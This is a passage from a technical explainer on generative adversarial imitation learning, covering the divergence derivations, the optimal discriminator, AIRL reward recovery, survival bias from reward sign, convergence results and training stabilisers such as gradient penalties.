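where $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The result is zero only when the two measures are equal. In the two-state task, a learner that stays with probability 10/11 has a divergence of 2.16 from an expert that stays with probability 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, two measures with no pairs in common would have a divergence of 13.86. A discounted visit to a pair that is missing from the recordings adds only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas under a constant $\psi$ it would have been infinitely costly.

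Adding the entropy term with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$ gives the GAIL objective:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D)] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one of many options. Ho and Ermon prove that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss gives a valid penalty in the same way, and each loss gives its own measure of the difference between occupancy measures.

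When the entropy weight $\lambda$ is zero, the expert's occupancy measure exactly minimizes the objective. Any positive $\lambda$ shifts the solution towards a more random policy, so in the two-state task the learner would stay more often than the expert. Ho and Ermon used $\lambda = 0$ on every task except one with a robot arm. But Proposition 3.2 relies on the entropy term, so removing it weakens the link to IRL. Once the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly, the ideal classifier outputs one half everywhere and every pair has cost $-\log 2$. All policies are optimal under that cost, so reinforcement learning started afresh on it need not return the expert's policy.

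### Weak points in the derivation

The derivation lets the cost be any function of state and action, but in practice the classifier is a neural network with limited capacity. This limit has the same effect as adding an indicator penalty to $\psi_{GA}$. GAIL can therefore fail for the same reason as apprenticeship learning, because it does not penalise differences that the network cannot represent. But a network can represent far more than a handful of chosen features, and training determines which differences it detects.

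Limiting the classifier's capacity helps because the expert's occupancy measure is not known exactly. When actions are continuous, a learner almost never repeats precisely the same action as one in the recordings, so an unlimited classifier could memorise the recorded pairs and separate them perfectly from the learner's. The divergence would then be at its maximum for good and bad policies alike and would give training no signal. The classifier has to be flexible enough to detect real differences but too smooth to memorise the data, and Proposition 3.2 does not specify how to balance the two. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners commonly regularise the learned reward to limit overfitting and keep the learning signal useful.

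A more serious gap is that the saddle-point argument requires convexity, but the objective isn't convex in the policy network's weights. Ho and Ermon point out that $\psi$ only has to be convex as a function of the costs. That is enough to define the right target, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient steps on the weights will reach it.

The proof depends heavily on convexity, as Song and colleagues' extension to several agents shows. A single agent's optimal policies form a convex set, so adding an entropy term selects one of them. Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, do not always form a convex set, so Song and colleagues had to assume a unique solution. Their theorem also considers how each learner behaves when it acts alongside the other experts. Those experts' policies are unavailable during training, so the practical algorithm uses the other learners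 instead.

The objective also assumes that the classifier is optimal for the current policy. Any weaker classifier gives a lower value, so a low value can mean either that the learner is close to the expert or that the classifier is poor. Ho and Ermon's algorithm takes one gradient step on the classifier per round. A classifier that starts from its previous weights may stay near the optimum if the policy changes slowly, which is one reason to keep policy steps small.

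Proposition 3.2 minimises over all policies, including the expert's, but a network may be unable to represent the expert's policy, for example because it is too small. The GAIL objective is still defined in that case and favours the closest occupancy measure available. However, the set of occupancy measures that the network can produce need not be convex, so the minimax argument no longer applies.

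In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied imitators that cannot represent the expert's policy. Their algorithm, OVI, asks the expert for actions in states that the learner reaches. They proved it can match the expert's expected reward if the learner can represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward after each action. The value function can be much simpler than the policy, since an expert may choose among equally good actions in a complicated way. The number of queries in their guarantee grows with the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. In simulated control tasks, OVI's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's, which was 64 units wide.

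Viano and colleagues also proved that recordings alone cannot provide this benefit in general. Without stronger assumptions, any method that has only recordings needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies grows, even if it can represent the reward function. Neither theorem covers GAIL, which can act in the environment but cannot query the expert.

### Convergence guarantees

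In 2016, it was not known whether alternating updates reach the expert's policy. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) describe the first results in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*. A 2019 analysis proved convergence to the unique saddle point for linear systems with quadratic costs. A 2020 analysis covered general environments but guaranteed convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and training stalls, and the policy there may be far from the best one.

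Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, gave the first guarantee that GAIL with neural networks converges to a global optimum. They used two-layer networks for the policy and the reward, and alternated single update steps on each. They measured the gap between the learned policy and the expert as the expert's largest advantage in expected reward under any reward function the network can represent. After $T$ rounds, this gap is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus a bias from the penalty on rewards.

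The conditions are demanding. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as $T^6$. For 500 rounds, which Ho and Ermon used on most of their robot tasks, $T^6$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. The environment's transition probabilities must have a particular linear structure. The learner must also visit the expert's states often enough in every round to keep the ratio between their visits bounded. It is doubtful that this last condition holds early in training, because a simulated humanoid that falls over within a second hardly visits the states of one that walks.

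Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to a mixture of policies. Before each run, the program randomly picks one of the $T$ policies from training and follows it to the end. The mixture's expected reward is the average of the $T$ policies' expected rewards, but its runs can vary as the coin-tossing expert's did in the previous section.

Guan and colleagues dropped the linear structure and instead required the objective to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single peak. Their algorithms take many reward steps for each policy step to approximate the exact inner maximisation that the derivation assumes. The number of reward steps needs to grow only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

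The problem remains non-convex in the policy, but for policies stored as a table of action probabilities, Guan and colleagues proved *gradient dominance*, which means that the gap to the best policy is at most a constant times the steepest available improvement. A policy with no improving direction must therefore be optimal. For trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the policy update that GAIL uses, the total number of samples needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ with an entropy term and as $1/\epsilon^3$ without one. For the other methods they studied, it grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

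Adding a strong enough penalty on the reward parameters makes the objective strongly concave in them, and Guan and colleagues note that practitioners often add a penalty. A reward network is not generally concave in its weights, so the penalty has to outweigh the network's curvature. A stronger penalty also weakens the guarantee, which bounds the gap to the expert by the error $\epsilon$ plus the largest value the penalty can take.

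These results say little about how many demonstrations GAIL needs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, separated the two kinds of data for environments and rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. With tasks of $H$ steps, $K$ practice episodes and $N$ demonstrations, the average gap per episode is at most of order

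$$\frac{H^2 d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{H^{3/2} d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. More practice shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the guarantee cannot improve beyond what the demonstrations allow. Their algorithm is also deliberately optimistic about actions it has seldom tried, which makes it explore. GAIL explores only through the randomness of its policy, which may be why Zhang and colleagues needed to assume that the learner visits the expert's states.

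Later work extended such guarantees from linear features to general function classes. Zhou and colleagues' survey of this work lists two such algorithms, from 2024 and 2026. In the worst case, both need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes to reach error $\epsilon$, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

Two 2026 results achieve the faster rate of $1/\epsilon$, at which reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as much data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied the entropy-regularised problem with rewards that are linear in known features. They proved that with unlimited data this problem is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the expert's behaviour most probable. The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories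 and the learner's approaches the best value the reward class allows at a rate of $1/N$, even if the class does not contain the true reward. Their proofs also cover continuous states and actions, while Ho and Ermon's assume both are finite.

In September, Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound of order $1/K + 1/N$ for general function classes and stochastic experts. Their algorithm penalises squared rewards, averaged over the expert's and the learner's visits, and also penalises the policy for differing from a reference policy. If the reference policy is uniformly random, the policy penalty is equivalent to the entropy term in GAIL. The squared penalty gives the reward problem enough curvature to offset much of the sampling error, which would otherwise limit the rate to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

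The faster rate applies to the objective with both penalties. Zhou and colleagues warn that it does not carry over directly to the plain difference in expected reward between expert and learner, because the penalties move the solution away from the expert. Foster, Block and Misra had already proved that, for this difference, general policy classes can require on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations when the expert's policy is stochastic. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the class of reward functions is convex, but the class of functions that a fixed-size neural network can represent is generally not convex.

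## The discriminator and the cost it supplies

The GAIL objective contains a maximum over all discriminators. For a fixed policy, a short calculation gives the best discriminator and hence the cost of each state-action pair. The formulas below use the rescaled occupancy measures, which sum to 1.

### The best discriminator for a fixed policy

With $\rho_E$ short for the expert's occupancy measure, each state-action pair adds

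$$\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)\log(1-D(s,a))$$

to the discriminator's score. An unrestricted discriminator can have a different value at every pair, so one can maximise each of these terms separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_\pi/D = \rho_E/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}$$

If the learner and the expert supply equal numbers of samples, $D^*$ is the learner's share of the visits to the pair. Putting $D^*$ back into the score gives

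$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\log\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_\pi+\rho_E} + \rho_E\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi+\rho_E} = D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) - \log 4$$

Both denominators are twice the average $m = \frac{1}{2}(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. Taking the factor of 2 out of each logarithm subtracts $\log 2$ once for the learner and once for the expert. The two remaining KL divergences make up the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Ho and Ermon mention the shift but don't give its size. The score is $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$ when the two occupancy measures are equal, and 0 when they have no pairs in common.

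Suppose a task has only three state-action pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's visits, $\rho_\pi$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expert's visits, $\rho_E$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator, $D^*$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Cost, $\log D^*$ | −0.288 | −0.693 | −1.79 |

The score is −1.136, which is 0.25 above $-\log 4$, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.25. Many texts define the divergence as half this quantity, which makes it about 0.125.

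### A cost that changes with the policy

All three costs are negative, but if runs have a fixed length, only the differences between them matter. The learner overuses pair 1, which has the highest cost, and underuses pair 3, which has the lowest. Moving 0.1 of its visits from pair 1 to pair 3 lowers its expected cost by 0.15 and reduces its divergence from the expert from 0.25 to 0.13. In general, a small enough shift in visits that lowers the expected cost also lowers the divergence, because $\log D^*$ is, up to a constant, the rate at which the divergence changes with the visits to each pair.

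Larger steps can overshoot. If the costs stayed fixed, the lowest-cost policy would visit only pair 3, and its divergence from the expert would be 0.43, higher than at the start. A discriminator retrained on that policy would give pair 3 the highest cost of the three. GAIL therefore has to keep updating the discriminator as the policy changes.

The costs are also weak evidence of what the expert wants. Pair 3 has a cost of −1.79 because this learner visits it less often than the expert does. If the learner made 0.9 of its visits there, the cost would be −0.44, even though the expert's behaviour and aims would be the same. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, every pair has the same cost, so a new policy could learn nothing about the task from the final discriminator.

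### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

A reward that remains usable after training would be useful when the environment changes. If someone moves a wall in a maze, a copied route may run into it, but a reward for reaching the goal still applies. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to recover such a reward.

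Their discriminator reverses Ho and Ermon's labels. It estimates the probability that the *expert* produced the pair, written here as $D_E = 1-D$. Most later papers follow this convention, but some mix the two. For example, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* prints the objective with Ho and Ermon's labels next to rewards that make sense only with the reversed ones. A programmer who copied both formulas would reward the learner for behaving unlike the expert.

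AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D_E(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

The program can compute $\pi(a|s)$ from its own policy, so it only has to learn $f$. When its policy matches the expert's, $D_E$ is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but here this implies $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s)$. An action that the expert takes 90% of the time has $f = -0.11$, and one that it takes 10% of the time has $f = -2.30$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that these values only encode the expert's action probabilities, which one can also estimate directly from the recordings.

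Used as a reward, this $f$ encourages a policy to repeat the expert's actions even where they no longer make sense. It mixes the immediate reward for an action with the value of where the action used to lead. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned functions of the state:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Over a run, all the $h$ terms cancel except $-h(s_0)$, because each later state's $h$ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount. No policy can change the starting state, so the remaining term doesn't affect which policy is best. The function $h$ can therefore account for how promising each state is, leaving $g$ to represent the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably connected, and the true reward depends only on the state.

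They tested the idea by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run after two of its legs had been shrunk and disabled. The rewards in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over five runs, were as follows (higher is better):

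| Method | Changed maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy from the original environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The comparison with GAIL is uneven because the GAIL policy was not trained in the new environment. The second row is a fairer control. That policy had the same training as the one in the first row and still failed, so the state-only reward seems responsible for the improvement. But restricting the reward to states can hurt imitation in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 892 there, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version and 1,643 for GAIL.

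### When the recovered reward is wrong

The proof needs strong assumptions, and Kang shows that the ambiguity returns if any of them fails. One assumption is that the true reward depends only on the state, which rules out, for example, a penalty for harsh braking. If $g$ can also depend on the action, infinitely many pairs of $g$ and $h$ fit the same behaviour.

Another assumption is that the environment is deterministic. If braking on an icy road causes a skid half the time, $h(s')$ takes one value after a skid and another after a normal stop. But $\log \pi_E(a|s)$ is a single number for braking in that state, so the two sides may never be equal. Replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value removes the mismatch, though Kang shows that this alone does not make the reward unique. Training also has to reach the exact saddle point, which is hard to guarantee with neural networks.

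The assumption about connected states is less obvious. If a robot on a chequerboard must move to a neighbouring square of the other colour at every step, every route visits black squares on alternate steps. A bonus for each black square therefore doesn't change the robot's behaviour, and the demonstrations don't show whether the expert's reward includes one. But if the robot is later able to stand still, a policy trained on a reward with the bonus may just stay on a black square. Fu and colleagues' condition rules out such cases by requiring that a chain of states link any two states, with each adjacent pair in the chain reachable in one step from a common state.

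*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that even that condition is not always enough, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large random environments almost always satisfy this rank condition, and conclude that the poor transfer reported in several studies comes from noisy training, not from AIRL itself. But a robot alternating between one black and one white square also satisfies the rank condition, and the bonus is still undetectable, so the rank condition isn't sufficient on its own.

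A more promising remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned from two experts works in any environment if the experts share a reward and their environments differ enough. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small changes to the environment. On the chequerboard, a second expert that could stand still would show whether black squares are worth staying on.

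AIRL and GAIL also assume that the demonstrators are good. A standard discriminator treats everything in the recordings as expert behaviour, including a novice's mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) addresses recordings from people of unknown and mixed ability.

### Turning the discriminator into a reward

There are several ways to turn the same discriminator into a reward. Ho and Ermon's cost of $\log D$ is equivalent to a reward of $-\log(1-D_E)$, which is always positive. Another common choice is $\log D_E$, which is always negative. AIRL uses $\log D_E - \log(1-D_E)$, which can have either sign and, for the best discriminator, equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. In the three-pair example the rewards are:

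| Reward | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D_E)$ | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| $\log D_E$ | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| $\log D_E - \log(1-D_E)$ | −1.10 | 0 | 1.61 |

All three rank the pairs in the same order. Their signs matter when an episode can end early, because most programs give no reward after the end. A positive reward at every step then encourages the learner to keep the episode going, while a negative one encourages it to finish as soon as possible.

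*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* illustrates this *survival bias* with a task in which the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes back to the first state once before finishing. The best discriminator gives the backward step a reward of 0, but the learner receives 0.69 each time it moves from the first state to the second, and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward is 2.44 for the detour, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

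A better discriminator does not solve the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward of $R$ for the expert's action and 0 for any other. If the expert finishes in 20 steps, its total discounted reward is about $18R$, while a learner that forever alternates between an expert action and a step back gets about $50R$.

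The bias arises because the program leaves out the visits to the absorbing state after a run ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* restores these visits and lets the discriminator assign them a reward. Because the expert reaches the goal sooner, it spends more time in the absorbing state, and the discriminator gives that state slightly more than 0.69 per step. In the detour example, the expert's route is then worth 70.0 and the detour 69.0.

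This bias can affect training greatly. In one experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, training with the positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned the task. The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the one-legged robot falls, a learner using an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5 reached a reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. It did this without demonstrations because it was rewarded for staying upright.

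Allowing rewards of both signs helps only partly. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so AIRL's rewards are mostly negative and the learner may learn to end episodes early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a similar risk in tasks that can end in either success or death, where dying may be the quickest way to stop heavy penalties.

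Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a pattern consistent with this. AIRL's reward did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots with fixed 1,000-step episodes. On small Atari-style games that could end early, AIRL's reward and $\log D_E$ both did poorly.

Chirra and colleagues also used a language model to search for a better formula, testing 200 candidates on one of the games. With $x = \log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the best was

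$$r(x) = 0.5\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1]$$

In the three-pair example, this formula gives rewards of 0.03, 0.25 and 0.80. The 0.03 is for the pair that the learner overuses, which gets 0.29 under GAIL's reward. The formula beat the older ones on the other games and on most measures for the robot tasks. But its reward is never negative, so it still favours survival. This may have helped in the games, where staying alive gives the player more time to score.

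### Other measures of difference

Each choice of reward corresponds to a measure of the difference between the learner and the expert. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and AIRL's to the *reverse* KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$, which heavily penalises a learner for going where the expert seldom goes. The *forward* KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)$, heavily penalises a learner for neglecting something the expert does.

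The choice of divergence matters most when the learner can't match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle equally often on the left and the right, and the learner's steering must follow a single bell curve. The learner tends to choose one side under the reverse divergence, but under the forward divergence it tends to cover both sides and may often steer into the obstacle.

A sensible divergence can still produce a poor training signal. FAIRL, which is based on the forward KL divergence, uses the reward $-x e^x$. In the three-pair example the rewards are 0.37, 0 and −8.05, so the first step would move the learner away from pair 3, which it should visit more often. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL performed poorly on the robots and the games, and suspect that its unbounded penalties destabilise training.

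All of these measures depend only on the ratio between the expert's and the learner's visits to each pair, not on how similar different pairs are. Where a recorded driver always steered 1.3 degrees, a learner that steers 1.4 degrees counts as no closer than one that steers 10.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes similarity into account. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the learner's visits to turn them into the expert's, so in this example it is 0.1 for the first learner and 8.7 for the second. It can also be written as

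$$W(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) = \max_{c}\; \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)$$

where the maximum is over cost functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. This is the apprenticeship learning objective from the previous section with a different class of cost functions. The discriminator becomes a smooth cost function whose output need not be a probability, and it can show a learner which way to move even if its behaviour has nothing in common with the expert's.

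The drawback is that someone must define the distance. In driving, they must decide how many degrees of steering are equivalent to a metre per second of speed, and a poor choice can make an important difference look small. Chirra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to judge finished policies during their search, but their discriminator was an ordinary classifier.

### Learning without the expert's actions

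Videos of people performing a task show what happened but not the muscle movements or control signals behind it. A discriminator that needs state-action pairs can't use them. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, instead gave it pairs of consecutive states, $(s,s')$. Their method matches how often the learner and the expert make each transition:

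$$\rho^s_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

The rest works as in GAIL, with $D(s,s')$ in place of $D(s,a)$.

Single states would give the discriminator too little information for some tasks. A car driving clockwise around a circular track visits the same positions as one driving anticlockwise, but the transitions between them are different. In simulated control tasks, Torabi and colleagues' method performed about as well as methods that had access to the expert's actions. They tested it with hand-defined state features and with raw images.

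Several policies can produce the same transitions, so the learner may not recover the expert's policy. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment. That is reasonable if only the outcome matters. But if two actions lead to the same next state and one uses twice as much fuel, the discriminator can't tell them apart, and the learner may match every transition while using much more fuel.

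## The training loop

The discriminator's costs are valid only for the policy it was trained against, so GAIL alternates between updating the two. Ho and Ermon's Algorithm 1 starts with random weights $w$ for the discriminator $D_w$ and $\theta$ for the policy $\pi_\theta$. In each round, it runs the policy, updates the discriminator and then updates the policy.

### One round of training

In round $i$, the program runs the current policy in the environment and records a batch of trajectories, $\tau_i$. It then moves the discriminator's weights in the direction

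$$\nabla_w\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\log D_w(s,a) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_E}\log\big(1 - D_w(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau_E$ stands for the expert's recordings, $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of state-action pairs in the learner's batch and in those recordings, and $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term raises $D$ on the learner's pairs and the second lowers it on the expert's. The pairs that the discriminator scores wrongly have the most influence on the update. If the network's last operation is a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, a learner's pair contributes a gradient of size $1-D$ at the sigmoid's input. This is 0.9 for a pair wrongly scored 0.1 and 0.1 for a pair scored 0.9. The program takes one step with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

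The updated discriminator gives each recorded pair a cost of $\log D_{w_{i+1}}(s,a)$. From these, the program estimates the *cost-to-go*, the expected discounted total cost of taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. For the pair recorded at step $t$ of a run, it adds up the costs from that step onwards:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx \log D_{w_{i+1}}(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \log D_{w_{i+1}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 \log D_{w_{i+1}}(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) + \cdots$$

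Suppose a car can correct its course firmly or slackly, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, so each has an immediate cost of −0.69. The discriminator also outputs 0.5 for the ten steps after the firm correction, but after the slack one the car drifts and the discriminator outputs 0.9 for those ten steps. With Ho and Ermon's discount factor of 0.995, the cost-to-go over all eleven steps is −7.44 for the firm correction and −1.72 for the slack one.

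With $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\tau_i}$ standing for an average over the batch, the gradient for the policy is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\tau_i}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q(s,a)\big] - \lambda \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta)$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ points towards weights that make the action more probable, and $Q$ scales it. Because lower costs are better, the program steps against the gradient. All the costs are negative, so an action must be judged by how its cost compares with the average for its state. Ho and Ermon trained another network, a value function, to estimate that average and reduce the noise in the gradient. If the two corrections are equally likely, the average is −4.58. The slack correction's cost is 2.86 above the average, so the step makes slack steering less probable.

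### Why the policy step needs reinforcement learning

An image generator passes its images directly to the discriminator. Since both are neural networks, backpropagation can compute how each of the generator's weights affects the discriminator's output. In GAIL, the environment comes between the policy and the discriminator. An action changes later states through the transition probabilities, which the program can sample from but cannot differentiate. The policy gradient doesn't require differentiating them because it differentiates only $\log \pi_\theta$ and takes the consequences of each action from the policy's recorded runs.

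Backpropagating through the action alone, with the state held fixed, ignores everything that happens after the current step. In the steering example, it would not distinguish between the two corrections. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, added this gradient to the main one only when the two pointed in similar directions. This made no difference to the results because the directions almost never agreed.

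### Step size and entropy

TRPO, the policy update that GAIL uses, limits how far the policy can move in one round, as measured by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states in the batch. Distance between weights would be a poor measure because a small change to one weight may alter the policy's behaviour more than a large change to another. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution. The mean angle can shift by about 0.14 degrees per round if the standard deviation is 1 degree, but by only 0.014 degrees if it is 0.1 degrees.

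Ho and Ermon limit the step size because a finite batch gives a noisy gradient, and a large step in a bad direction could ruin the policy. Small steps also keep the policy near the behaviour on which the discriminator was trained. A large step might take it into states that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the policy's earlier samples.

The entropy term has the same kind of gradient, with $-\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ in place of $\log D$. Its effect is to change the cost of each step to

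$$\log D(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The entropy term gives an action with a probability of 0.01 a bonus of $4.6\lambda$, and one with a probability of 0.99 a bonus of only $0.01\lambda$. The policy therefore keeps trying alternatives for longer. Ho and Ermon needed the term only on Reacher, the robot-arm task. With four demonstrations, $\lambda = 0.001$ raised the average reward from −67 to −32, still far from the expert's −4. With eleven demonstrations, it did not help.

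### The cost in practice

In the original experiments, the policy and the discriminator each had two hidden layers of 100 units. The amount of practice depended on the task:

| Task | Rounds | State-action pairs per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, Mountain Car, Acrobot | 300 | 5,000 | 1.5 million |
| Reacher | 200 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 500 | 50,000 | 25 million |
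| Humanoid | 1,500 | 50,000 | 75 million |

All but the first row ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each expert demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs, so the smallest dataset for Hopper had about 200 pairs, compared with 25 million from practice. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have to drive non-stop for 29 days to take 25 million steps.

GAIL needs much of this interaction with the environment because TRPO is *on-policy*, meaning it uses each batch for one update and then discards it. An *off-policy* method stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* trained both the policy and the discriminator this way and cut the interaction needed by a factor of 10 on average. It recalculated the reward with the latest discriminator each time it drew an old step from the buffer, since a reward stored earlier would be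 out of date. Replacing TRPO with its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is still nearly on-policy, gave a smaller reduction, from about 25 million steps to 10 million in one comparison.

### A discriminator that wins too early

An untrained policy behaves so unlike the expert that the discriminator soon separates them almost perfectly and outputs nearly 1 for everything the learner does. If one action scores 0.999 and a worse one 0.9999, their costs are −0.001 and −0.0001, so the costs barely distinguish the two actions. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) notes that a constant reward gives an expected policy gradient of zero, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions.

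An overconfident discriminator can also cause sudden jumps. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes discriminators that are nearly certain a poor action came from the expert. With $D = 0.0001$, the cost of such an action is −9.2, compared with −0.69 for an undecided discriminator, so the next policy step strongly favours the poor action.

A common remedy is a *gradient penalty*, which adds the following term to the discriminator's loss:

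$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_{s,a}D(s,a)\| - k)^2\big]$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength, and $k$ is the target for how fast $D$ changes with its input, often 1. In the original form, the program evaluates the penalty at random points between the expert's pairs and the learner's. The penalty stops the discriminator from jumping from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance, so behaviour slightly closer to the expert's gets a slightly better score. *Spectral normalisation*, which has a similar aim, rescales each layer's weight matrix so that the layer cannot stretch differences between inputs.

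Blondé and colleagues found that the penalty was decisive for off-policy training. Without it, their learner collected almost no reward on most of six simulated tasks, and spectral normalisation alone helped only slightly. Adding the penalty brought the learner close to the expert. On-policy GAIL could still learn well without the penalty. Across five tasks, it learned faster without the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, and faster with it on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. The penalty also gave the best performance on Humanoid.

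They attribute the difference to the *critic*, the network that estimates the cost-to-go in off-policy training. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, so a spike in the reward can become a spike in its estimates, and training then pushes the policy toward that spike. An on-policy method adds up rewards over long runs, which dilutes a single spike.

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited the discriminator's information instead. Their discriminator first converts each state into a noisy code, and training adjusts the noise so that the code carries less than one bit of information on average, too little to separate the two sides perfectly. They trained a simulated humanoid on one motion-capture clip per skill and measured the average error in its joint angles, in radians (lower is better):

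| Method | Backflip | Dance | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.17 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Bottleneck with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Ordinary GAIL already learned to run fairly well, so the stabilisers made the most difference on harder skills. Each method had only three training runs, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

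### Irrelevant cues

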